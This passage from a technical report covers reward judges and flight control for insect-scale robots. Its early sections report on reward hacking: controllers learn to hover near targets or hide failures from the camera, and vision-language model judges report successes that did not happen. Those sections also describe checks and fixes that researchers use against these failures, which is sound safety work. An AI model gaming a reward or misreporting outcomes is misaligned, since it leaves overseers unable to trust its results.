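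| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

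Some of the false successes resembled the 2017 trick. The general-purpose models treated a blocked view of an object as evidence that the robot had lifted it, or counted a gripper near an object as a grasp.

SOLE-R1's resistance to reward hacking came partly from training on failures. The researchers simulated failed attempts by inserting random actions into expert demonstrations, so that the robot might, for example, drop an object it had picked up. They also played some segments of real videos backwards. Without the simulated failures, training on only expert videos and reversed segments led to substantially more reward hacking. Controllers were credited with progress for hovering near the target, lining up with it or hiding the failure from view. In an expert video, a gripper that reaches a handle nearly always goes on to pull it, so a judge trained on such videos gets few examples of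 reaching without pulling.

The comparison between judges wasn't entirely even. In the physical tests, SOLE-R1 received images from cameras on the robot's wrist and over its shoulder, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro received only the shoulder view. The researchers had found that wrist views made the general models worse, and that the combined image sometimes led them to report several robots. Both general models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. The physical tests covered six tasks, with one training run (one random seed) for each task and judge, so chance could explain some of the differences there. The simulated tests used three seeds.

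### When the usual checks pass

In one of Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments, a simulated arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, and a vision-language model classified each attempt as a success or a failure. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model often classified an attempt as a success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

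Measuring true success separately would expose that failure but can miss others. In *CriticHack*, a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. When the researchers trained on the simulator's record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

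Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure about 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to score low. Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

The study explains the result with a simple model of training. Suppose π₀(τ) is the probability that the starting controller produces a behaviour τ, and r(τ) is the judge's score for it. Training with a penalty for moving far from the starting controller ideally produces

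π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β),

where a large β means gentle training. Under gentle training, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, successes 0.64 and all attempts together 0.32. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures were well above average, so both increased. The judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen.

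The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer's scores, and 10.0 per cent after training on the completion record. This is stronger evidence than the physical tests of SOLE-R1 provide, because it covers three training runs for each reward and 120 trials, but it concerns only one task.

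Engineers can apply the rule before training because it needs only the starting controller's attempts. They run the controller, label the outcomes, and check whether any kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and it correctly predicted the direction of the effect in all nine of the study's main experiments. On a physical robot, a person could label that many videos by hand. But people must know which failures to label, so the check could miss a trick that appears only during training.

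The researchers also found a fix in simulation. After each attempt, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts, and training increased the rate of these failures by only 1.9 points.

### Making a judge harder to fool

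The wording of a task can change a judge's score. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used models to score videos of physical robots under several wordings of the same instruction. One model gave a video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the rewording switched between describing an action and describing its result, GPT-5.1 gave 30 per cent of the videos a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. RoboReward 4B, a smaller model trained specifically to score robots, did so for about 9 per cent. Training normally uses one fixed wording, so if that wording biased the judge, it would skew the scores of all attempts in the same direction.

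Gumbsch and colleagues turned this sensitivity to their advantage with a method called Demo2Reward. Before training, one model repeatedly rewrites the task instruction while another uses each version to judge clips cut from a few expert demonstrations. The method keeps the instruction with the highest value of

(share of failures correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes correctly accepted).

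In a can-placing task, the judge using the original instruction accepted every success but also 26.1 per cent of the unfinished attempts, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. With the chosen instruction, it accepted 68.8 per cent of the successes and no unfinished attempts, for a score of about 1.007. Successes have a small weight because the researchers judged that missing one only slows learning, while rewarding a failure teaches the wrong behaviour. But an instruction that made the judge reject everything would score nearly as high, at 1.000, so the researchers ran the search several times and picked the best result.

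On a physical arm putting a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction gave a success rate about 20 percentage points higher than the original after roughly 100 attempts. It did about as well as a hand-defined success test, averaged over three runs. The zero false-acceptance rate offers limited reassurance because the unfinished clips all came from expert demonstrations. None showed a robot that had learned to look successful, and SOLE-R1's expert-only test suggests that such attempts matter most.

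Another approach is to ask the model an easier question. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models are better at judging whether a robot has finished a task than at estimating its progress. Their method, VLMeg, first generates a video of the robot succeeding from its starting position. It then finds the frame of the actual attempt that most resembles the end of that video. If the resemblance isn't close enough, the attempt gets no success reward. Otherwise, VLMeg asks GPT-5.5 whether the frame shows the task complete, supplying the starting image and an image of success for comparison.

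Adding the comparison images raised the model's accuracy on a tap-closing task from 42 to 100 per cent. When the arm was in a very different position from the expert's, the model recognised only 20 per cent of successes, even though nothing blocked the view. VLMeg beat five other reward models on all 12 simulated tasks. It also beat one reward model on three physical tasks, although people stepped in to guide the robot during the physical training.

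VLMeg adds a separate reward for resembling the generated video, because an untrained controller succeeds too rarely to learn from success alone. Without the final check by GPT-5.5, a controller could earn a high reward by copying the arm's movements without moving the object. That check has to be reliable because, when an attempt fails, picking the best-looking frame selects the moment that looks most like success.

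*RoboReward* supports the opposite choice, because controllers in three simulated tasks learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned verdict of success or failure. The two findings may be compatible, since *RoboReward*'s controllers could already do part of the task, while VLMeg's simulated controllers started from scratch and had the extra reward to guide them.

Lee and colleagues also trained a physical arm using different judges and then ran 20 trials on each of two tasks:

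| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B also had the lowest average error of 22 models on the study's benchmark of recorded attempts. But in Schroeder and colleagues' tests, where robots started with random movements, it produced almost no successes outside one of the simulators. A model can judge recorded videos accurately and still guide a robot poorly when the robot behaves unlike anything in those videos.

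### What this implies for very small robots

The rest of this section is inference, because none of these experiments involved a gram-scale robot or a flying one.

The judge's size is not an obstacle, because training happens offboard. The harder problem is getting images that show what happened.

In the physical tests of SOLE-R1, the judge received images 384 pixels wide. If such an image covered a flight volume half a metre wide, each pixel would span 1.3 mm, so a robot hovering just short of a flower could look the same as one touching it. Across 10 m of orchard, each pixel would span 26 mm, and even a 9 cm Crazyflie would be only three or four pixels wide. A closer camera would show more detail but would have to follow the robot.

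Brief events would also be harder to catch. The SOLE-R1 arm took one action per second, and the judge scored one image per action. At that rate, the 1.29 g flapping robot at its top measured speed would travel 68 cm between images, farther than the flight volume extends. Engineers could film faster and score the video after landing. Ten seconds at 100 frames per second makes 1,000 frames, which would take SOLE-R1 about 17 minutes to score at its reported speed and GPT-5 about two and a half hours.

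A camera on the robot would give a closer view of the flower, but the controller would then also decide where the camera points. The controller might learn to fly the robot in until petals fill the picture, whether or not the robot delivers any pollen. The 1.29 g robot has no such camera yet, so palm-sized drones would have this problem first.

With many identical robots in view, a judge might also credit one robot with another's work. This would resemble the wrong-drawer problem, because the images would show a real success but the reward would go to the wrong controller.

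Small robots have an advantage here because many of their tasks can be checked without relying on the judge's camera. A motion-capture room can measure hovering directly, and a person can check a flower for pollen under a microscope. Checking every flower would defeat the purpose of an automatic judge, but a person could check the results of about a hundred early flights and compare them with the judge's scores before training begins. Checking more samples during training would help catch tricks the robot learns later.

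## How insect-scale flying robots stay in control, and how they lose it

A sound reward and a reliable judge determine only what a controller learns to aim for, and the robot still has to stay upright. Kim, Hsiao and colleagues note in *Acrobatics at the insect-scale* that most flying robots under a gram fly for less than ten seconds at a time. The robots discussed below weigh between 0.08 and 1.52 g, so the evidence, unusually for this report, comes from insect-scale machines. But all of them flew on a tether, in or beside a laboratory.

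### The loop in a flapping-wing robot

The 1.29 g robot that Hsiao and colleagues flew uses three sensors to control its flight. A 14 mg motion sensor contains an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measures how fast the body is turning. A 13 mg time-of-flight sensor measures the distance to the surface below by timing reflected light. A 90 mg optical flow sensor, in effect a tiny camera, measures how fast the ground moves across its image.

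None of these sensors measures the robot's sideways position, so the software works it out in three stages:

1. It adds up the gyroscope's readings to get the tilt, and uses the accelerometer to correct errors that build up.
2. It converts the measured distance into a height. A tilted beam travels farther to reach the floor, so the height is roughly h = d cos θ, where d is the distance and θ the tilt.
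3. It converts optical flow into speed, roughly v = h × (apparent motion of the ground − the part due to the robot's own turning). Adding up the speed over time gives the position.

The second and third stages also use the commanded thrust to predict how the robot should be moving, and blend that prediction with the measurement. Splitting the work into stages keeps the arithmetic small enough for a 7 mg processor, but it also means that an error in tilt causes errors in height, speed and eventually position.

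The controller compares the estimate with the target 480 times a second and sets the strength of each of four wing modules. Each module beats its wing 330 times a second using a soft artificial muscle, a cylinder that lengthens and shortens as the voltage across it changes. A higher voltage produces a bigger stroke and more lift. When the left side produces more lift than the right, the body rolls and slides to the right.

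Turning on the spot (yaw) is harder. A quadcopter does it by speeding up the rotors that spin one way and slowing the others, which produces a net torque. A flapping wing beats back and forth, so its drag cancels out over each stroke. The 0.75 g robots from the same MIT laboratory can't produce any yaw torque. In *Insect-Scale Tailless Robot with Flapping Wings* (2024), Jimbo, Ozaki and colleagues tilted the wings of a 1.52 g robot to produce yaw torque, and suppressed its yaw drift in a tethered flight.

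### Why small bodies need fast corrections

Halving every length in a flying robot's design makes it tip with twice the angular acceleration for the same percentage imbalance in lift. The robot's weight falls to an eighth, and so does the lift needed to hover. The wings also sit half as far from the centre, so the imbalance produces a sixteenth of the torque. But the moment of inertia, the body's resistance to being turned, is proportional to mass times length squared, so it falls to a thirty-second of its original value.

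In 2014, Fuller, Helbling and colleagues described an 80 mg flying robot that tumbles without continuous correction. They put a gyroscope on it, and it hovered for two to five seconds at a time.

*Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer model of a 0.75 g robot, with a modelled mass of 0.8 g, a moment of inertia of 43.8 g·mm² and wings that act 15 mm from the centre line. If the wings on one side produce 5 per cent too much lift, the excess force is about 0.2 millinewtons and the angular acceleration is about 67 radians per second squared. Without drag, the robot would tilt past 45° in about 0.15 seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to react, let alone steer.

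### What a gram can carry

Most sensors are too heavy for an insect-scale flying robot, regardless of their accuracy. The 80 mg RoboBee could carry 40 mg, according to *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle*. The optical flow sensor on a 1.29 g robot weighs more than the entire RoboBee.

Hsiao's group therefore made the robot bigger. They lengthened the artificial muscles by half, which raised the lift of each wing module from 410 to 600 mg. The robot weighs 1.05 g without its 244 mg package of sensors, processor and circuit boards. With the package on board, its maximum lift is 1.9 times its total weight. Earlier flights had suggested that accurate path-following needs a ratio of at least 1.3.

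Hovering takes 2.04 watts for the muscles and up to 0.12 watts for the electronics. The estimator and controller together use about a quarter of one processor core, and the second core is idle. This spare capacity is still tiny compared with what image recognition needs, though special-purpose chips may change what is possible. MIT (2026) announced one that builds detailed 3D maps in real time using about as much power as a single LED.

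Smaller robots will need different sensors altogether. The lightest gyroscopes weigh about 15 mg by the NSF's account, more than a whole gnat-sized robot of 10 mg. The University of Washington (2023) describes a replacement that uses an accelerometer and an optical flow camera. The accelerometer detects the drag of the air on the body and so gives the airspeed, and combining this with the camera's measurements lets the robot estimate the wind. Its designers took the idea from fruit flies. (Other controllers borrow from insect vision and nervous systems, and small networks are also easier to prove things about.)

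### Flights on onboard sensors

On most flights, the 1.29 g robot used its own sensors but relied on an external computer. A motion-capture system recorded its true position for comparison. Errors here are root-mean-square values, averages that give large errors extra weight.

| Flight | Computation | Duration | Top speed | Sideways error | Height error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover at 5 cm | offboard | 12 s | – | 3.24 cm | 0.25 cm |
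| Hover at 10 cm | offboard | 12 s | – | 3.65 cm | 0.26 cm |
| Between points 40 cm apart | offboard | 7 s | 68.4 cm/s | 4.52 cm | 0.78 cm |
| Circle 18 cm across | offboard | 7 s | 59.3 cm/s | 6.09 cm | 0.34 cm |
| Hover at 7.5 cm | onboard | 10 s | – | 2.17 cm | 0.32 cm |
| Between points 30 cm apart | onboard | 7 s | 19.8 cm/s | 2.21 cm | 0.57 cm |

Height is accurate because a sensor measures it directly. Sideways position is about ten times less accurate in the hovers, because the software has to estimate it by adding up speeds. The second onboard flight was much slower than its offboard counterpart, so the onboard flights' apparently better results don't show that moving the computation onboard improved anything. Hsiao and colleagues conclude only that moving it made little difference, whereas replacing the tracking cameras with onboard sensors raised the hovering error by 65 per cent.

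The robot also left the tracking area and landed on a sunflower. An operator steered it with a joystick along a 1.2 m route through plants and obstacles. One run took 30 seconds, and another, with the obstacles closer together, took 15. A third flight tested reliability. These were not demanding outdoor tests. At least two of the flights began within range of the tracking cameras and flew out of it, an external computer did the calculations, and a wire supplied power throughout. The paper's main text gives errors for repeated flights but no count of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

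Steering by joystick also makes route planning look easier than it would be at higher speeds. The researchers estimate from these flights that an automatic route planner would need to make only one or two decisions a second. On the 30-second flight the robot averaged 4 cm/s, so it would cover 2 to 4 cm between decisions. At 2 m/s, the same decision rate would leave 1 to 2 metres between decisions.

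### Copying an expensive controller into a small network

Flying at 2 m/s is possible, but so far only with cameras and a computer outside the robot. The aerobatics study started from a model-predictive controller, which plans by simulating the future. It uses an equation of motion, x′ = f(x, u), to predict the next state x′ of the robot from its present state x and a command u. It then searches for the sequence of commands that minimises

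the sum over future steps of (distance from the planned state)² + (distance from the planned command)²

with suitable weights, while keeping every command within what the wings can deliver. It applies the first command, measures again and repeats the search. This handles somersaults well, since it takes account of the limits on the wings, but it is far too slow to run hundreds of times a second on a small processor.

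So the researchers ran it in simulation and trained a small neural network to copy its answers, a method called imitation learning. First they simulated many flights with random disturbances and drew a box around the planned path at each moment, large enough to contain the disturbed flights. They call the resulting corridor a tube. Then they needed examples of what to do everywhere inside it. Running the full search for each would have taken too long, so they recorded how the command changes with small changes in the state, as a matrix K, and estimated the rest:

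u ≈ u_path + K (x − x_path).

One simulated demonstration produced 100,000 to 400,000 examples this way. The networks that flew best were also fine-tuned on three to six more demonstrations.

The robot reached 197 cm/s, about 5.5 times the previous record for its size. It did ten somersaults in 11 seconds with a position error of 2.49 cm, less than the 4 cm width of its body. Precision matters because each flip starts where the last one ended. Jonathan How, one of the senior researchers, told MIT that "the robot will just crash" if small errors creep in over ten flips.

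Hsiao and colleagues tested how fast the network needs to run by slowing it down during rapid dashes between two points. It normally issued 1,000 commands a second, although the wings accepted a new voltage only once per beat, 330 times a second. At 200 commands a second or more, every flight succeeded and the position error changed by no more than 119 per cent, which they call moderate. At 50 a second, the error rose by 472 per cent and the success rate dropped by 60 per cent.

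At 2 m/s, the robot travels 1 cm between corrections if they come at 200 Hz, and 4 cm, its own width, if they come at 50 Hz. Rotation is more demanding. The robot turned at up to 2,030 degrees a second in a single flip, and at that speed it would turn about 10° between corrections at 200 Hz and about 40° at 50 Hz.

The network can also be made smaller. It has 14 inputs, two hidden layers of n artificial neurons each, and three outputs, so each command takes about n² + 17n multiplications. That is 18,560 with the usual 128 neurons per layer and 200 with eight, over 92 times fewer. With eight neurons per layer, the robot still flew stably, but its position error was 126 per cent higher. The full network's error on this kind of dash was about 1.3 cm, so the smaller network's was probably around 3 cm.

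That seems an excellent tradeoff for a robot with a 7 mg processor. However, the small network was tested on dashes, not somersaults, and it still received its position from the tracking cameras. With onboard sensing, the estimator's error would add to the network's own.

### Ways to lose control

Wind is the most obvious threat. The 0.75 g robot completed five flights of repeated dashes in a 1.6 m/s wind, which is barely a light breeze. Its error was 4.58 cm, about 59 per cent more than in still air. The researchers' simulations suggest a top speed somewhat above 3 m/s. An orchard robot with a top speed of 3 m/s, flying into a 5 m/s wind, would be blown backwards at 2 m/s however good its controller was.

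The robot also disturbs the air it flies in. In a fast descent, it sank through air it had just pushed down and lost about 5 per cent of its lift, which the controller made up. The disturbance is a bigger problem during landing. Purdue University's *Purdue professor helps tiny Robobee learn to land softly* (2025) explains that air rebounding from the ground destabilises the RoboBee, which weighs a tenth of a gram and may then bounce and tumble. Harvard's Christian Chan said the team used to switch it off just above the surface and "just drop it, and pray that it will land upright and safely". Long jointed legs and a controller that adapts to the changing airflow have since improved its landings.

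At this size, a small assembly error is large relative to the part, so no two robots are quite alike, and the researchers have to measure the relation between voltage and lift separately for every artificial muscle. As a test, they deliberately added a 33 per cent error to that relation, different for each wing module, and the robot finished its course with an error of 4.72 cm. Nobody will calibrate thousands of robots by hand, so this may be the study's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to build that many.

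Sensor drift is harder to overcome. The 1.29 g robot's estimates of its orientation and position drift by about 1.2 degrees and 0.5 cm every second. At that rate, the position estimate would be off by 30 cm after a minute, enough to miss a flower. The accelerometer can correct the tilt estimate by sensing the direction of gravity, but it can't correct the heading. Vibration from the wings makes drift worse, so the builders had to find a circuit board thick enough to damp the vibration. They also correct the gyroscope using its average error on earlier flights, but the correction will presumably be wrong if the sensor has warmed up since then.

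The estimator can also be wrong when a sensor is working perfectly. The time-of-flight sensor measures the distance to whatever is below, so its reading drops when the robot flies over a flower, just as it does when the robot loses height. This helped on the sunflower flights because the robot rose over obstacles without any command. The same control loop would make it descend over a hole or past the edge of a table. Optical flow has a similar weakness. On the first sunflower flight, the operator climbed before reaching the flower, partly because the flower's surface might disrupt the speed estimate.

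Parts wear out quickly at 330 beats a second. Kim and colleagues put the fatigue limit of the plastic film used for hinges at 300,000 bends, or about 15 minutes of flapping. The limit for the protein in an insect's wing hinge is 300 million. When they ran an older hinge until it broke, the wing began to move abnormally after about 200 seconds, and then a crack tore through the hinge within four wingbeats, or 12 milliseconds. A 480 Hz controller can make about six corrections in that time, but it can't repair the hinge. A runtime check might detect the abnormal motion before the hinge tears, although the warning could be short.

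Extending the hinge along the whole wing cut the peak stress more than a thousandfold in simulation. The new robot hovered for 1,000 seconds, and the new hinge showed no damage after a total of 2,500 seconds of flapping. Eight hours of pollinating would be more than eleven times as long as that total.

A robot's short lifespan causes control problems even before anything breaks. Kim and colleagues point out that when a robot lasts only a few minutes, its builders have little time to measure its forces and tune its controller. An earlier robot could somersault but not recover before it hit the floor, because its force measurements came from too few tests.

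The last danger is specific to learned controllers. Each aerobatic network was trained on only one planned path and the tube around it, so its commands outside that tube are unpredictable. The robot can't control its yaw, so it easily drifts to headings absent from the training examples. The researchers corrected for this by rotating the coordinates before passing them to the network, which works because gravity and lift don't depend on which way the robot faces, but no similar correction exists for the disturbance from a tangled power wire.

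In the ten-flip flight, the wire wrapped around the body twice, but the network kept the robot under control. In another flip, the wire pulled the robot out of the tube, and a conventional controller took over and landed it on its feet. The software constantly compares the robot's position, speed, tilt and rotation with the limits of the tube, and switches to this controller if the robot stays outside for too long. The controller first stops the spinning and brings the robot upright, ignoring its position, and only then lands it.

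This is a proper runtime check, with a safe state to go to, and it takes very little computation. It compares twelve numbers with upper and lower limits, which any processor that can run the controller could also do. Its weakness is that the tube came from simulated disturbances, so it marks the region where the network was trained but doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe there. It also would not detect an approaching wall, which takes a different kind of check.

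### Carrying a monitor or surviving the crash

In the published demonstration, the check relied on outside cameras. On a robot that flies using its own sensors, the check and the controller would use the same estimate of the robot's orientation and position. If that estimate was wrong and showed the robot upright and on course, the controller would act on the error and the check would miss it. Running the check on the unused processor core would protect against a crashed program but not against a wrong estimate. The monitor would need its own sensors to be independent of the controller.

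The 1.29 g tethered robot could already carry a backup. Its four wing modules can lift 2.4 g in total, so it could weigh up to about 1.85 g and keep a lift-to-weight ratio of 1.3. That leaves about 0.55 g, enough for a second copy of the entire 244 mg package. But the robot still lacks batteries and power electronics, and Hsiao and colleagues expect that adding these 1 to 1.5 g of parts will already require a robot 15 to 35 per cent larger. Once it carries a battery, each milligram of monitor will shorten its flight time.

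A second optical flow sensor would also share the first one's weaknesses, since a blank floor would defeat both. A different kind of sensor would be more useful. The accelerometer that measures airspeed can weigh as little as 2 mg, according to the NSF, and might detect when a robot that should be hovering is sliding sideways. This is a suggestion, not a tested design.

The alternative is to accept some crashes, since small bodies fall slowly. Using the drag figure from the aerobatics simulation, a 0.8 g robot would stop accelerating at about 3.9 m/s and land with about 0.006 joules however high it started, much the same as if it fell off a table. The drag figure describes an upright robot in ordinary flight, so the result for a tumbling one could differ a good deal. Cutting the power requires no estimator or working controller, and it may be an acceptable safe state for a robot like this,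 though not for a one-kilogram show drone.

Soft muscles also help the robot survive. Kim and colleagues hit a flapping wing with a stick, and the stroke returned to normal within four beats of the stick being removed. Their robot, however, carried no sensors or processor that could break. A soft actuator and flexible wings also let the butterfly-sized flyer that Owens describes recover from being crushed. Small robots can still be fragile. RoboBee's rigid piezoelectric muscles break easily, which is why its builders worked so hard on landing. The soft aerobatic robot's builders call its wings fragile too, and they wrote the handover to a second controller partly to avoid hard crashes.

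There is therefore much better evidence that these robots are harmless to people than that the robots themselves survive. Cutting the power protects bystanders even if the robot never flies again, but it is less helpful to a rescue team whose robot has dropped into the rubble.

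## Controllers modelled on animals or produced by evolution

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram, less than a thousandth as much as the 1.29 g robot. With roughly 166,700 neurons, it keeps level in gusts, dodges a swatting hand and finds its own food. Engineers who need a controller for a very small machine therefore often copy one from an insect or imitate the evolution that produced it. Such a controller is not necessarily safe, and the evidence on safety comes from simulations and from robots of 26 g or more.

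### Reflexes and rhythms

In the early 1980s a typical mobile robot built a map, planned a route and only then moved. Rodney Brooks, who co-wrote "Fast, Cheap and Out of Control", replaced that sequence with layers of reflexes that all run at once, a design he called the subsumption architecture. The bottom layer might turn the robot away from obstacles, the next make it wander, and a third steer it towards a target. Each layer reads the sensors directly, and a higher layer can override a lower one. Brooks used this design for Genghis, a six-legged walking robot of about a kilogram.

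If the target-seeking layer crashes, the robot still wanders and avoids walls. But higher layers override lower ones, so a target-seeking layer that keeps running with a fault can suppress the wall-avoiding reflex. A runtime check reverses this priority by letting a simple protective rule override target seeking.

Walking and flapping also need a steady rhythm. Animals produce it with central pattern generators, neural circuits that keep a beat going while feedback adjusts it. In a robot, a sine wave can do the same job. El Filali, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware*, flew a 26 g butterfly-like robot whose wings each follow

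wing angle = A sin(2πft + φ) + o(t).

Here A is the size of the stroke, f its frequency (normally 3.25 beats a second) and φ its timing. A small neural network sets only the offset o, which moves the midpoint of the stroke. Moving both midpoints in the same direction pitches the robot up or down, and moving them in opposite directions turns it.

The researchers also trained a network to produce the entire wing command, including its rhythm. This network worked near 3.25 Hz, but its output became irregular at 2, 3 and 4 Hz. With a separate rhythm generator, an error in the network can still tip the robot over, but it can't stop the wings from beating. In five untethered indoor flights, the robot followed its commands with typical errors of 6.3° in pitch and 8.9° in heading. Nobody has yet tested it in wind.

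### Steering by the flow of the scene

When a robot moves, nearby objects sweep across its view faster than distant ones. In a corridor, it can steer away from the wall that seems to move faster. *Vision and Control for Insect-scale Robots* (2025), a dissertation from the University of Washington, describes a related method that uses learned patterns of this visual motion to hold a heading in a corridor without a map.

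Honeybees use the same kind of signal to land. As a bee descends at speed v from height h, the ground below seems to expand at a rate D = v/h. If the bee keeps D constant, its height falls as

h(t) = h₀e^(−Dt),

where h₀ is the starting height, and its speed falls in proportion. At D = 1 per second, it descends at 2 m/s from a height of 2 m but at only 10 cm/s from 10 cm. A robot can do this without measuring its speed or height separately.

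The method becomes more sensitive to changes in speed near the ground. At 2 m, a change of 0.1 m/s changes D by 0.05. At 10 cm, the same change alters D by 1, as much as the target value, so a controller that corrects well at 2 m may overreact just before touchdown. The method also depends on the surface below. The drone in *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2023) relied on that surface being flat and static, which rules out waving grass.

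*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) combines flow with memory on a small physical drone. Honeybees make short flights around the hive before foraging to learn what its surroundings look like, and the drone does the same around its home. During this learning flight, the drone adds up its movements to estimate the direction and distance home, and a neural network learns to predict both from a panoramic image. The drone can then fly far away and return by adding up its movements again. Once it is near home, the network corrects the accumulated drift.

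The network's predictions can be surprisingly poor. Suppose the drone is a distance r from home and takes a step of length s in a direction that is wrong by an angle α. Its new distance r′ satisfies

r′² = r² + s² − 2rs cos α.

For short steps, r′ is smaller than r whenever α is below 90°. Errors in the indoor tests were mostly below 40°.

The drone came within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 m. On flights of 200 to 600 m over open ground, it succeeded about 70 per cent of the time (80 per cent in light wind and 50 per cent in strong wind). Sun glare and camera tilt caused most of the failures. These percentages are based on only four or five flights in each setting, and the researchers had to put landmarks on the open ground.

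The networks take up 3.4 and 42.3 kB, so either would fit into the Crazyflie's 192 kB of working memory. But the drone ran them on a Raspberry Pi 4, a circuit board that weighs more than a Crazyflie. A gram-scale version would need a smaller computer and a much lighter panoramic camera.

### Spiking networks and event cameras

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a number at every step. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs as a voltage that slowly leaks away, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron emits a pulse and resets. If few neurons emit pulses, a processor can skip most of the arithmetic. An event camera saves work in a similar way, because each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes.

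The butterfly robot ran spiking networks on a processor that costs about five dollars. The networks took 680 microseconds per decision and drew 27 milliwatts, compared with 1,059 microseconds and 33 milliwatts for an ordinary network. The ordinary network had not been optimised for that processor, so the true advantage may be smaller.

On the 27 g Crazyflie drone, the spiking controller in *Neuromorphic Attitude Estimation and Control* (2024) issued commands 500 times a second and followed tilt commands with an average error of 3.0°, compared with 2.7° for the drone's regular software. Zango and Lan conclude that on standard tiny drones, the extra hardware or emulation that spiking networks need often outweighs their savings compared with a well-tuned conventional controller.

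In *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026) combined an event camera with spiking networks for both vision and steering. Their drone reached a target behind obstacles in seven of ten indoor trials and nine of ten outdoors. The steering network used about an eighth of the power of its conventional counterpart, but it ran on an Intel chip that was incompatible with the onboard computer. The chip stayed on the ground and the drone received its steering decisions by radio, so a lost link would have cut off its steering. The drone was also far from insect scale, because it carried a powerful Nvidia computer for the vision networks.

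In simulation, the system succeeded in all 48 trials at a top speed of 2 m/s, but in only 45 of 48 at 0.5 m/s. At low speed, distant obstacles trigger fewer pixels, so the drone judges their distance less well. This is awkward for a safety system, since slowing down is the usual response to uncertainty. With only 48 trials at each speed, the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers attribute it mainly to the lack of triggered pixels.

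### Controllers built from maps of insect brains

A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) turned the connectomes of two fruit flies, one female and one male, into spiking networks and connected them to simulated bodies. Much of the wiring worked without training. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and pushing a leg joint activated the muscles that resist the push.

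Muñoz Arias then replaced the simulated muscles with motors, springs and other actuators. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 combinations. But neither network could hold the body upright or coordinate six walking legs. In free flight, the body tipped past 45° within 28 to 245 milliseconds. Stable flight required a separately trained controller, which the brain network could steer.

Such additions can account for more of a controller's performance than they appear to. Minnick and colleagues reported that a simulated fly with the real wiring could navigate by smell, while one with shuffled wiring could not. In Muñoz Arias's reconstruction, the fly reached 22.8 of 32 food sources on average with the real wiring and 6.2 with the shuffled wiring. However, the network affected steering only through one number, which scaled a handwritten rule. With that number fixed, the fly reached 23.5 sources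 with the real wiring, 22.9 with the shuffled wiring, and 24.8 with the relevant neurons disabled.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) used a worm's connectome to make a simulated fly body walk realistically. This worked because a trained network translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements. A realistic gait is therefore weak evidence that a controller has inherited anything from the animal.

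In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated fly learned to move with less practice when its network followed the wiring of a real fly brain (its connectome) than when it followed other designs. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) adds distance measurements to a navigation network based on fly wiring. This network needs about a fifth to a third of the arithmetic of two conventional image networks. It held up best when vision failed completely or the scene flickered, but one of the conventional networks did better when only the left eye failed. No physical robot has yet flown with the fly-based network.

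Hobbyists have been quicker to try such controllers on hardware. *Мухе дали камеру и четыре мотора. Получился летающий нейроконтроллер* (Antipov, 2026) describes a mini-drone in which a simulation of the male fly's nervous system set the thrust. An open hand in front of a camera made the drone rise, and a fist made it hover. Its maker says it had no conventional flight controller, but he still had to choose which neurons received the image and how neural activity drove the motors.

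*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a small walking machine driven by the same map. Simulating 20 milliseconds of the fly's activity takes about 85 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and 14 on a desktop graphics card, so the computer has to stay offboard. The motors stop if no commands arrive for half a second. This delay is suitable for a walking machine, but an insect-scale flyer would tip over before the half second was up.

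### Evolved controllers

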